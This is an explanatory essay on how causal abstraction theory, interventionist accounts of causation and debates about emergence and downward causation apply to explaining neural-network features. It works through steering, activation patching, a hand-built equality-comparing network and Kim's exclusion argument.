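# Causal abstraction and emergence: explaining neural network behaviour without downward causation

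## The question and the ideas it rests on

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain what a neural network does by finding the causal mechanisms inside it. Much of their work concerns features. A feature is a property of the network's internal activity, often a pattern across many of its units, that researchers take to stand for something (the language of a text, say, or a landmark) and to affect what the network computes next. They often write that a feature "drives" a network's behaviour. Causal abstraction is a formal theory of when a claim like that is true, given that the network consists only of simple arithmetic units. The theory draws on philosophical work on causation, and it raises an older question about emergence, which is how the properties of a whole relate to those of its parts.

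In a standard experiment, a researcher holds one feature in a language model far above its usual value and asks the model ordinary questions. If the feature is one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model starts to bring the bridge into unrelated conversations. Apart from that one adjustment, the network computes each of its internal values from earlier values and fixed weights, by rules that contain no term for bridges or any other concept. It seems natural to say that the feature caused the change in the answers, so the question is what the feature did in a network that works this way.

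### Neurons, layers and features

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, for instance one that turns negative values into zero:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The output $a$ is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, while the activations change with each input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of earlier layers as its input.

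A typical language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each one, usually thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Some parts of a layer also use the lists of earlier tokens. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. An entry in the residual stream is a sum of many outputs, not the activation of a single neuron, but the difference doesn't affect the puzzle, so "the neuron level" will refer to both.

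A feature is often a direction in the space of these numbers. In a network with only two units, whose activations are 3 and 4, the feature might be the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its value is the sum of each activation times the matching entry of the direction: $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. To raise the value by 10, an experimenter adds ten times the direction to the activations, which become 9 and 12, and the value becomes 15. Researchers call this steering. A real model has thousands of entries to sum instead of two, but steering it still consists entirely of changing activations.

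Researchers first looked for one neuron per feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on image classifiers suggested that single neurons might encode attributes such as *red* or *vertical edge*. Researchers then found neurons that responded to several unrelated properties. The leading hypothesis to explain this is superposition, on which a network stores its features as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but a large space can hold far more that are almost at right angles. The network can then represent more features than it has neurons in a layer. Raising one feature slightly shifts the readings of others, but the network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are active at once. On this hypothesis,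 a typical feature involves many neurons, and a typical neuron takes part in many features.

The word "feature" is confusingly used for both the pattern inside the network and the thing in the input that the pattern stands for, such as the bridge itself. Williams and colleagues recommend calling the pattern the "vehicle" and the thing it stands for the "content", as philosophers do. The puzzle is about vehicles, since nobody thinks the bridge itself acted on the computation.

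### Interventions and causes

Whether the feature caused the changed answers depends on what causation is. Interventionism fits these experiments most directly. Its basic idea is that $X$ causes $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$. James Woodward surveys the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

A barometer shows how this differs from correlation. A storm often follows when the needle drops, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't change the weather. Falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm, and neither causes the other. If $X$ is the reading and $Y$ is the storm, seeing a particular reading changes the probability of a storm, so $P(Y \mid X=x) \neq P(Y)$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes $do(X=x)$ for setting the reading to $x$, which leaves the probability unchanged, so $P(Y \mid do(X=x))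 = P(Y)$.

The notation rests on a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the values of others. An intervention deletes the rule for one variable, sets its value from outside, and leaves every other rule unchanged. Neural networks suit this treatment unusually well. Each neuron's formula is already such a rule, the rules are known exactly, and an experimenter can overwrite any activation at will, whereas a meteorologist can't do the same with air pressure.

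Correlations can leave causal questions open even when the data are perfect, as an example of Woodward's shows. Take a model with two rules, $Y = aX + U$ and $Z = bX + cY + V$, where $U$ and $V$ stand for outside influences. Substituting the first rule into the second gives $Z = dX + W$, with $d = b + ac$ and $W = cU + V$. A model with this rule in place of the second implies exactly the same correlations among $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. But setting $Y$ to a new value changes $Z$ in the original model and not in the rewritten one, so someone has to set $Y$ and observe $Z$ to find out which model is right. In the same way, two accounts of a network can give the same predictions for every undisturbed run but different predictions when someone overwrites an activation.

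Not every way of changing $X$ counts as an intervention. Suppose a doctor gives patients a useless drug and they recover because being given it reassures them. The doctor changed whether they took the drug, and they recovered, but not because of the drug. Or suppose someone checks the air pressure before pushing the barometer needle and sets the needle to match. The storms will still line up with the readings. Woodward's conditions rule out both cases. The intervention must completely determine the value of $X$, must not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$, must not result from something that affects $Y$ by such a route, and must leave the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, apart from those on the path through $X$.

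The account concerns what *would* happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out, so the moon can cause the tides although nobody can move the moon. The account does not reduce causation to something else, because "intervention" is itself a causal notion. Woodward grants that this is circular but argues that the circularity does little harm, because testing whether $X$ causes $Y$ requires causal knowledge about how the intervention works, but doesn't require already knowing whether $X$ causes $Y$.

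The interventionist account also has consequences that some philosophers reject. It counts a gardener's failure to water a plant as a cause of the plant's death, because watering would have saved it. On rival theories that require a cause to transfer energy or some other conserved quantity to its effect, an omission causes nothing. A feature seems a better candidate for a cause on the interventionist view than on these theories, because it is hard to see what energy a feature could transfer beyond what its neurons already transfer.

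### Supervenience and realisation

The barometer and the air pressure are separate things, so one can change either while holding the other fixed, but a feature is not separate from the activations that make it up. In the two-unit network, no tool could raise the feature from 5 to 15 while leaving the activations at 3 and 4, because the feature's value just is a certain sum of the activations.

Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. High-level facts supervene on low-level facts when the high-level facts cannot differ unless the low-level facts do. Under Jaegwon Kim's stricter 1984 definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, anything with a high-level property must also have some low-level property that guarantees it. The strength of this guarantee varies. Some philosophers think that brain states guarantee conscious states only through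 laws of nature, so the guarantee might not hold if those laws were different. For a feature defined as a direction, the guarantee is arithmetic and would hold under any laws of nature.

The activations determine the feature's value, but not the reverse. Activations of 3 and 4 give a value of 5, and so do activations of 5 and 2.5 ($0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 5$). Each of these low-level states is a realisation of the value, and a value with many realisations is multiply realisable. The usual example from the philosophy of mind is a headache, which may occur with somewhat different brain states on different days.

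An intervention must leave the other causes of $Y$ alone. Because the feature supervenes on the activations, changing it always changes some of them. If the activations are causes of the model's answer, it seems that nobody can intervene on the feature properly. Interventionists disagree about whether the condition should apply when one variable supervenes on another.

### Weak and strong emergence

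"Emergence" covers at least two largely unrelated ideas. In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the low-level principles, and strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced from low-level truths even in principle.

His example of the weak kind is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. In the best-known automaton, the Game of Life, a small shape called a glider crawls diagonally across the grid. Few people would predict gliders from reading the rule, but anyone who applies it step by step will see one appear, because the rule and the starting grid fully determine what happens. Chalmers accepts only one clear case of the strong kind, consciousness, and that claim is contested. In 1990 he included neural networks and the Game of Life in a list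 of familiar examples of emergence, and he held that the emergent properties in all of them can be deduced from the low level, though perhaps with great difficulty.

In the same 1990 note, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" because it depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to work out. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, proposes a definition that depends less on the observer. He says emergence occurs when a many-to-one map turns a detailed description into a coarser one that drops most of the detail but still predicts well. Temperature, the standard example, averages over the motions of particles, and the laws of heat work without tracking any single one. Rizi also gives the limits of the description in terms of the relative fluctuation, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ particles, from 10 per cent for a hundred particles to 0.1 per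 cent for a million. Chalmers and Rizi disagree less than it might seem, because the observer affects how surprising a pattern is but not how well a given coarse description predicts.

Weak and strong emergentists also disagree about causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on emergence, weak emergentists typically deny that high-level properties have fundamentally new causal powers, though they still think these properties play a distinctive causal role. Strong emergentists hold that high-level properties do have new powers, which the parts lack.

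Machine-learning researchers use "emergent" in yet another sense, for an ability that small language models lack and sufficiently large ones have, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Emergence in this sense is a difference between networks of different sizes, whereas the puzzle about features concerns two descriptions of a single network at a single moment. The puzzle would arise even if every ability improved smoothly with scale.

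### Downward causation

If a whole has causal powers of its own, it might affect its parts, which is called downward causation. Information Philosopher's *Downward Causation* traces the idea to the neuroscientist Roger Sperry in 1965 and the phrase to the psychologist Donald Campbell, whose chapter *‘Downward Causation’ in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* came out in 1974.

Campbell was interested in evolution. The website Counterbalance gives the example of a termite's jaw, which shows how selection can work as a cause from above. The termite's genes direct the making of the proteins that form the jaw, which is a bottom-up explanation. But the termite has those genes because termites with useful jaws survived and bred, and that is a fact about whole animals in their surroundings. Training a network is similar, since the quality of the whole model's output determines how the weights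 change. This does not help with the puzzle, though, because the weights are already fixed during the steering experiment.

Sperry wrote about the mind and brain, and his claim was closer to the one that matters here. He thought that mental states arise from brain activity and also play a causal role in it. He compared this to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries all its molecules along regardless of what each might do on its own. But the forces on the molecules, from each other and from the ground, already explain each molecule's path, so the example shows at most that "the wheel rolled" is a good summary of their motion.

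A more demanding version of downward causation would need new laws. Chalmers describes laws under which a certain high-level configuration of parts has consequences that do not follow from the ordinary low-level laws and the starting conditions. He finds the idea coherent but knows of no established case, though he thinks the likeliest candidate is the collapse of the quantum state on measurement, as some physicists interpret it. In a neural network, such a law would make some neuron take a value other than the one its inputs and weights give. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* defends one of the milder kinds, which is compatible with weak emergence and so does not require the parts to depart from the rules that govern them.

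### Three answers

On one view, the feature had no effect of its own. The experimenter changed a few thousand activations, which changed later ones and eventually the output. "Feature" is a convenient name for a pattern in the activations, and calling the pattern a cause as well counts the same causes twice. Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known defence of this position.

Someone who takes the causal talk literally may answer that the feature acted downward, because it belongs to the whole network, or at least to a large population of its neurons, and made individual neurons do what they would not otherwise have done. The strength of this claim depends on the version of downward causation. Chalmers's configurational laws would make the neuron-level rules incomplete, while Bedau's weaker notion would leave them complete.

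Alternatively, the feature may be a real cause in a coarser description of the same process. The computation would then have two causal models, one with a variable for every activation and one with a few variables for features, much as a gas can be described by the motion of its particles or by its temperature. "The feature changed the answer" would be true in the coarse model because intervening on the feature there changes the answer, and that intervention would correspond to a set of changes among the activations. The feature would not need to act on the activations from a higher level. Williams and colleagues cite causal abstraction as a formal treatment of the idea that high-level and low-level descriptions of a network can serve different explanatory purposes.

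## How a simple causal model can summarise a neural network

If features belong to a coarser causal model of a network, researchers need a way to check whether that model is right. A summary can be accurate and still be no use as a cause. Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was an important cause of heart disease, but in diet experiments, raising it sometimes made heart disease more likely and sometimes less. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, trace these conflicting results to the variable itself. The total combines LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can have the same effect on the total and opposite effects on the heart. So nobody can predict how raising total cholesterol will affect heart disease without knowing which kind went up.

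A feature could have the same fault, because different activations can give it the same value and might lead to different behaviour. Causal abstraction sets out the conditions under which a high-level variable does not have this problem.

### Causal models as sets of rules

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write a causal model as a pair, $\mathcal{M} = (\mathbf{V}, \mathcal{F})$, where $\mathbf{V}$ is a set of variables and $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of rules, or mechanisms. They assume that the rules never form a loop, which is true of a network whose layers run in order. One can then start from the variables that depend on no others and work forward until every variable has a value. $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{M})$ is the complete list of these values.

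Their example is a circuit for a task that psychologists call hierarchical equality. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can, and some researchers have argued that it takes a mind that manipulates symbols. The circuit has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three other variables, all of which take the value 0 or 1:

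$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. On the input $(1,1,0,1)$, the first two values are equal and the last two are not, so $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$.

Setting one or more variables to constants is a hard intervention. If $i$ is the intervention that sets $B_2$ to 1, then $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the circuit with only the rule for $B_2$ replaced. On the same input, $\mathcal{M}_i$ gives $C = 1$, although $A_3$ and $A_4$ are still unequal. Supplying an input is also a hard intervention, because the input variables have constant rules and an experimenter overwrites the constants.

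### When two models agree

Take a low-level model $\mathcal{L}$, with a variable for every neuron, and a high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ that someone proposes as a summary of it. Comparing the two requires two translations. The alignment map $\tau$ turns a complete list of low-level values into a complete list of high-level values. Another function, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the low-level model into an intervention on the high-level one. $\mathcal{H}$ is an exact transformation of $\mathcal{L}$ if

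$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every low-level intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. The left side describes someone who intervenes on the neurons, runs the network and translates the result. The right side describes someone who translates the intervention first and then runs the simple model. Both must end up with the same value for every high-level variable, including the intermediate ones.

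Total cholesterol fails this test. Suppose $\omega$ translates a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL into the same high-level intervention, "raise the total". The right side of the equation then gives the same prediction about heart disease for both diets, while the left side gives a different prediction for each.

Sums and averages don't always fail. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, go through a case from Rubenstein and colleagues in which averages work. There are $n$ causes $X_j$ and $m$ effects $Y_i$, and each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus some outside influence, $Y_i = \sum_j a_{ij}X_j + V_i$. Averaging the effects gives

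$$\bar{Y} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \Big(\sum_i a_{ij}\Big) X_j + \bar{V}$$

The sum in the large brackets is the total influence of cause $j$ on all the effects. If this is the same number $a$ for every cause, we can factor it out of the sum to get $\bar{Y} = \frac{an}{m}\bar{X} + \bar{V}$. The average cause is then enough to predict the average effect, no matter which individual causes went up. LDL and HDL have opposite effects, so we can't factor out a single number for them.

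The definition has two more conditions. First, every intervention on the high-level model must correspond to at least one on the low-level model, so that each high-level claim is about something an experimenter could in principle do. Second, if one low-level intervention includes another, its translation under $\omega$ must include the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a room that has two light bulbs, where removing both bulbs includes removing one.

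Rubenstein and colleagues wrote the definition for models with random variables, so their version compares two probability distributions. The simpler version above is enough for a neural network because the input determines the activations exactly.

### Why exact transformation allows too much

Beckers and Halpern showed that the definition allows pairs of unrelated models. For example, one model might describe the tides and the other an election. The background conditions are fixed so that each model has only one possible outcome, and the only intervention allowed is leaving the model alone. The alignment map sends every state of the tides to the one election result. The equation holds because there is only one case to check and the map gives the right answer by construction. A map in the other direction works the same way, so each model is an exact transformation of the other.

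Another of their examples, which is less artificial, compares a model in which $X_2$ copies $X_1$ with one in which the two variables are causally unrelated. Suppose the only interventions allowed on the first model set $X_1$, and the only ones allowed on the second set both variables to the same value. Every allowed intervention then leaves the two variables equal in both models, so the models count as equivalent even though only one contains a causal link. This happens because $\omega$ matches "set $X_1$ to 1" with "set both to 1", while $\tau$ leaves all the values as they are. If the two translations can be chosen separately, the choice of $\omega$ can hide a causal difference that $\tau$ would reveal.

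Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to let $\tau$ determine $\omega$. In their election example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model replaces the individual votes with each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group has a high-level counterpart because it fixes that group's total. Setting one person's vote has none, because the total still depends on the other 32. Choosing how to translate the states therefore also settles which interventions count and what each of them means.

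### Grouping the neurons

Beckers and Halpern considered several stricter definitions, ending with constructive abstraction, which they thought would be most useful in practice. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) adapt it to neural networks and argue that it gives mechanistic interpretability a theoretical foundation.

Constructive abstraction begins by sorting the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups. Each high-level variable $X$ gets one group, $\Pi_X$, and a map $\pi_X$ that translates the values of that group into values of $X$. Any low-level variables left over go into a group that the high-level model ignores. Together, the maps make up $\tau$. They also determine $\omega$, which covers the interventions that set every variable in one or more groups. $\mathcal{H}$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if it is an exact transformation under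 this $\tau$ and $\omega$.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such alignment breaks down into three operations:

- Marginalisation removes the variables that the high-level model ignores and connects whatever fed into them directly to whatever they fed.
- Variable merge turns each remaining group into a single variable, which still has all the detail of the group.
- Value merge then treats some of the different values of that variable as the same.

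Value merge is where multiple realisation comes in.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network of thirteen variables for which the equality circuit is a constructive abstraction. It has four inputs, two layers of four neurons and one output. Every neuron applies ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons in the first layer compare the members of each pair:

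$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. Otherwise one of them equals the gap between the two inputs and the other is zero. Their sum is therefore $a = |x_1 - x_2|$, and in the same way $h_3 + h_4$ is $b = |x_3 - x_4|$.

The four neurons in the second layer compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, $a$ and $b$. The output neuron adds the first two, which together make $|a-b|$, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

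$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|a-b| - 0.99(a+b)\big)$$

The network's answer is yes when $y$ is 0 and no when $y$ is positive. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.99, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ would give $1 - 1 = 0$, and the answer would be yes even though only one pair matched. With a factor of 0.99, the result is a small positive number, so the answer is no.

The alignment matches each $A_k$ with $x_k$, $B_1$ with the pair $(h_1, h_2)$, $B_2$ with the pair $(h_3, h_4)$, and $C$ with $y$. $B_1$ is 1 if $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 if they differ, and $B_2$ follows the same rule. $C$ is 1 if $y$ is 0. The circuit ignores the second layer. With inputs of 0 and 1, there are four cases:

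| First pair | Second pair | $a$ | $b$ | Sum before the last ReLU | $y$ | $C$ from the network | $C$ from the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network gets the right answer on all sixteen inputs, but this alone doesn't show that it computes the answer the same way the circuit does.

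### Swapping in values from another input

To test whether the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ plays the role of $B_1$, an experimenter has to change its values and observe the effect. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, does this with values that the network itself produces. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of a group of neurons. They then run it on another input, the base, while holding that group at the recorded values.

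With $(1,1,0,1)$ as the base, the first layer's activations are $(0,0,0,1)$, so $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. The output is 0.01, and $C = 0$. In the source, $(1,0,0,0)$, the first pair is unequal and $(h_1, h_2)$ is $(1,0)$. Patching these two values into the base run changes the first layer to $(1,0,0,1)$. Both gaps are now 1, the output is 0, and $C = 1$.

The circuit predicts this result. $B_1$ is 0 on the source input, and setting it to 0 in the base run, where $B_2$ is also 0, gives $C = 1$. The network's answer, yes, is wrong for the inputs, which are still $(1,1,0,1)$, but it would be right if the first pair were unequal, which is what the patched activations represent.

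The table covers every other swap of this kind. With inputs of 0 and 1, the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ can only be $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, and the same is true of $(h_3, h_4)$. The output depends on the two pairs only through $a$ and $b$, so any patch puts the network into one of the four rows. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues checked a larger network by computer. Each of its inputs is one of three shapes instead of one of two digits, which gives 81 possible input combinations and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each pair. The network and the high-level algorithm agreed in every case.

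A different circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows why the swap is necessary. It has a variable $D_1$ that is 1 exactly when the first pair is equal. Another variable, $D_2$, computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies $D_2$. This circuit gives the same answers as the original on every input, but patching $D_1$ changes nothing because no other variable depends on it. Someone who only read the values of $D_1$ would find the information about the first pair and might wrongly conclude that the circuit used it.

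Methods that use only inputs and outputs can't tell the two circuits apart either. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues make this criticism of LIME, a popular method that explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its outputs on similar inputs. The simple model may have a rich internal structure, but the fitting process doesn't connect that structure to the inside of the complicated model.

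In the worked example, "$B_1$ causes $C$" is true in the interventionist sense, since setting $B_1$ to a different value changes $C$. At the neuron level, setting $B_1$ to 0 means setting $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Neither model contains a rule by which $B_1$ acts on $h_1$ or $h_2$. The alignment map translates between the two descriptions, and this is no more a causal link than the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

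### Values that no input produces

An experimenter can also set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to values that the network would never produce, such as $(5,5)$. One of the two neurons computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the other computes $x_2 - x_1$, so they can't both be positive, whatever numbers the inputs are. Suppose the second pair is equal, so that $b = 0$. If the rule for $B_1$ applied here as well, it would give $B_1 = 1$, because 5 equals 5. Both pairs would count as equal, and the circuit would predict $C = 1$. But the network computes

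$$a = 5 + 5 = 10, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(10 - 0.99 \times 10) = 0.1$$

and so $C = 0$. The equation for an exact transformation fails.

The later neurons depend only on the sum $h_1 + h_2$. For any values that an input can produce, at least one of $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero, so they are equal exactly when their sum is zero. At $(5,5)$, they are equal but their sum is 10, and the rest of the network computes what it would for a large gap between $x_1$ and $x_2$. A rule that set $B_1$ to 1 when the sum is zero would get this case right but fail at larger values. With $(100,100)$ and $b = 1$, it would count both pairs as unequal and the circuit would give $C = 1$, while the network's output is $199 - 0.99 \times 201 = 0.01$, which gives $C = 0$. Both rules fit every run on an actual input, so such runs cannot show which is better.

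The solution is to make the alignment map partial, leaving it undefined for some values. Beckers and Halpern's definition requires every $\pi_X$ to cover all the values of its group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues drop this requirement and construct the map by running each input through both models and matching the group's activations to the value of the high-level variable. Activations that never occur get no translation. $(5,5)$ then counts as neither equal nor unequal, and the circuit makes no prediction about it.

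If the recipe fails, the proposed alignment is wrong. Suppose we match $B_1$ with $h_1$ alone. When $x_1 = 0$, $h_1$ is 0 whether $x_2$ is 0 or 1, but $B_1$ is 1 in one case and 0 in the other. No map from $h_1$ to $B_1$ exists, because it would have to send the same activation to two different values.

With a partial map, the circuit summarises what the network does in states it actually reaches and in states that combine parts of several such runs, but not in every state an experimenter could force on it. This matters for steering, because the researcher quite possibly holds the Golden Gate Bridge feature at a level that no text would produce. In that case, even a perfect record on interchange interventions would not guarantee that the high-level model predicts the result. The general definition of exact transformation allows a map that covers such values, but someone would have to test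 the map separately at those values.

Whether the circuit is an abstraction of the network also depends on which inputs we consider. The network above would work for many inputs other than 0 and 1, because subtracting $0.99(a+b)$ makes the sum negative for most pairs of unequal gaps. But it gives the wrong answer if both pairs are unequal and one gap is more than 199 times the other.

### Features that share neurons

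Constructive abstraction puts each neuron in at most one group. This suits the network in the worked example, which Geiger and his co-authors designed by hand, but not features that are directions, since a typical neuron takes part in many of those. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the same difficulty with an object's energy. Kinetic energy depends on mass and speed, and potential energy depends on mass and height, so the three quantities can't be divided into a separate group for each kind of energy.

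The remedy is to describe the low-level state in different coordinates before grouping anything. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show how this works in a model that outputs 1 when two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. Two units in the middle hold the inputs in a form rotated by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94x_1 + 0.34x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

Each unit depends on both inputs, so neither unit represents $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone. But the direction $(0.94, -0.34)$ represents $x_1$, because the value along it equals $x_1$, apart from rounding. The direction $(0.34, 0.94)$ represents $x_2$ in the same way.

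An experimenter can patch one of these directions in the same way as a group of neurons. On the base input $(1,0)$, the units are at $(0.94, -0.34)$ and the output is 0. On the source input $(0,1)$, the feature for $x_2$ has the value 1. To give it that value in the base run, the experimenter adds its direction to the activations, which changes both units, to $(1.28, 0.60)$. The feature for $x_1$ keeps its value of 1, and the output changes to 1.

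The experimenter has replaced only the part of each unit's rule that came from $x_2$, so each unit still depends on $x_1$. This is no longer a hard intervention on the units, because it doesn't set either of them to a constant. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this kind of edit an interventional. They count a set of these edits as legitimate only if the edits behave like hard interventions. Edits to two different features must give the same result in either order, and a later edit must completely override an earlier edit to the same feature.

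Trained networks seem to need this extra step. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that learned hierarchical equality from examples instead of having its weights set by hand. Researchers could not find groups of neurons that matched $B_1$ and $B_2$ directly, but the circuit did fit after they rotated the coordinates of a hidden layer. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a network implements a computation if the computation is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where a "translation" is a reversible change of coordinates, such as this rotation. How freely one may choose the translation is contested, and with enough freedom even the circuit with the idle $D_1$ counts as a version of the original.

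### How close is close enough

The equation for an exact transformation either holds or doesn't, and a simple model of a real network will rarely satisfy it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define a graded version with three parts: a measure of how similar the two sides of the equation are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the results into a single number.

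The best-known score of this kind is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. It is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\big[\,\text{output of } \mathcal{L}_i \text{, once translated} = \text{output of } \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\,\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution over interventions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and the brackets again stand for 1 or 0. If the base and the source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and IIA is simply how often the two models give the same answer.

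The circuit with the idle $D_1$ shows how ordinary accuracy and IIA can differ. It agrees with the original circuit on every input, so its ordinary accuracy is 100 per cent. To measure its IIA, we match $B_1$ with $D_1$ and choose the base and the source at random from the sixteen inputs. In half of the cases, the first pair is equal in one input and unequal in the other. The high-level model then predicts a changed answer, but patching $D_1$ changes nothing, so the model and the circuit disagree. In the other half, the model predicts no change, and they agree. The IIA is therefore 50 per cent, no better than guessing between two answers.

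The score depends on the choice of $P$. If the first pair had the same relation in the base and the source nine times out of ten, the idle $D_1$ would score 90 per cent. So an IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters picked the inputs and what an irrelevant variable would have scored. A high average can also include a few serious failures. Experimenters can instead report the largest disagreement over all the interventions, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that some uses, such as safety-critical ones, may require a perfect fit on a particular range of inputs.

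When the fit is imperfect, it can also be unclear which high-level model to prefer. Suppose a network matches the circuit except for one unequal pair of inputs, which puts it into the state that normally goes with equal pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that a more complicated circuit, with a rule that makes an exception for that pair, would fit the network exactly. Yet it seems natural to say that the network computes equality and gets this pair wrong because it misrepresents it. Only the simpler circuit, which fits less well, allows for that explanation. A model that fits perfectly therefore isn't always the best explanation, because one can often get a perfect fit by adding every mistake to the model as a rule.

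### Abstraction as a relation between questions

Researchers have proposed several other definitions of causal abstraction, and there is no agreement about which to use when. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, bring many of them into one framework using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes combine. They start from queries, the questions we can use a model to answer, such as what the output will be for a given input if someone sets $B_1$. An abstraction pairs queries of the high-level model with queries of the low-level one. As in the earlier definition, answering the low-level query and then translating the answer must give the same result as translating first and then answering the high-level query.

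In Lorenz and Tull's terms, a downward abstraction maps each high-level query to a low-level one. In the worked network, "what happens to $C$ if someone sets $B_1$ to any given value?" would map to "what happens to $y$ if someone sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to any given values?" An upward abstraction maps low-level queries with specific values to high-level ones. For example, "set the pair to $(1,0)$" and "set the pair to $(0,1)$" both map to "set $B_1$ to 0". The function $\omega$ in an exact transformation is upward in this sense. Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward kind is often more fundamental, and they prove that filling in specific values in a downward abstraction gives an upward one.

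"Downward" refers here only to the direction in which one translates the questions. It has nothing to do with downward causation.

Lorenz and Tull also treat interchange interventions as a separate type of query, because in a neural network it may be more natural to consider only the values that actually arise. The circuit is an abstraction of the worked network for interchange queries, but under the rule that $h_1 = h_2$ means "equal", it fails for queries that may set the neurons to any numbers, such as $(5,5)$.

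Lorenz and Tull's main addition is a stricter relation called mechanism-level abstraction. The older definitions compare two models' answers to whole queries, and each answer may depend on many rules at once. The new one also requires each rule of the high-level model to have its own counterpart among the low-level rules. The worked network appears to meet this condition for the values that arise in it. The rule for $B_1$ corresponds to the two neurons that compare $x_1$ with $x_2$, and the rule for $C$ to everything from the second layer onwards. They characterise mathematically which groupings of variables have this property, but leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction have it.

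## Whether the neurons leave the feature any causal work

A high-level model can predict the result of every intervention correctly even when it is unclear whether its variables cause anything. In the network that compares two pairs, changing $B_1$ changed the answer, as the circuit predicted. But the neurons in the first layer already determined the answer, so there may have been nothing left for $B_1$ to cause. Jaegwon Kim made this kind of argument about the mind, and it applies to neural networks almost unchanged.

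### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim's opponents were non-reductive physicalists, who hold that mental properties depend on physical properties, are not identical to them, and nonetheless have physical effects. Suppose someone decides to raise an arm and the arm goes up. Let $M$ be the decision, $P$ the brain state that realises it, and $B$ the movement. The argument has four premises:

- Supervenience: the decision cannot change unless the brain does.
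- Distinctness: $M$ is not identical to $P$, because a different brain state could have realised the same decision.
- Closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- No systematic overdetermination: physical events do not regularly have two separate causes that would each have been enough.

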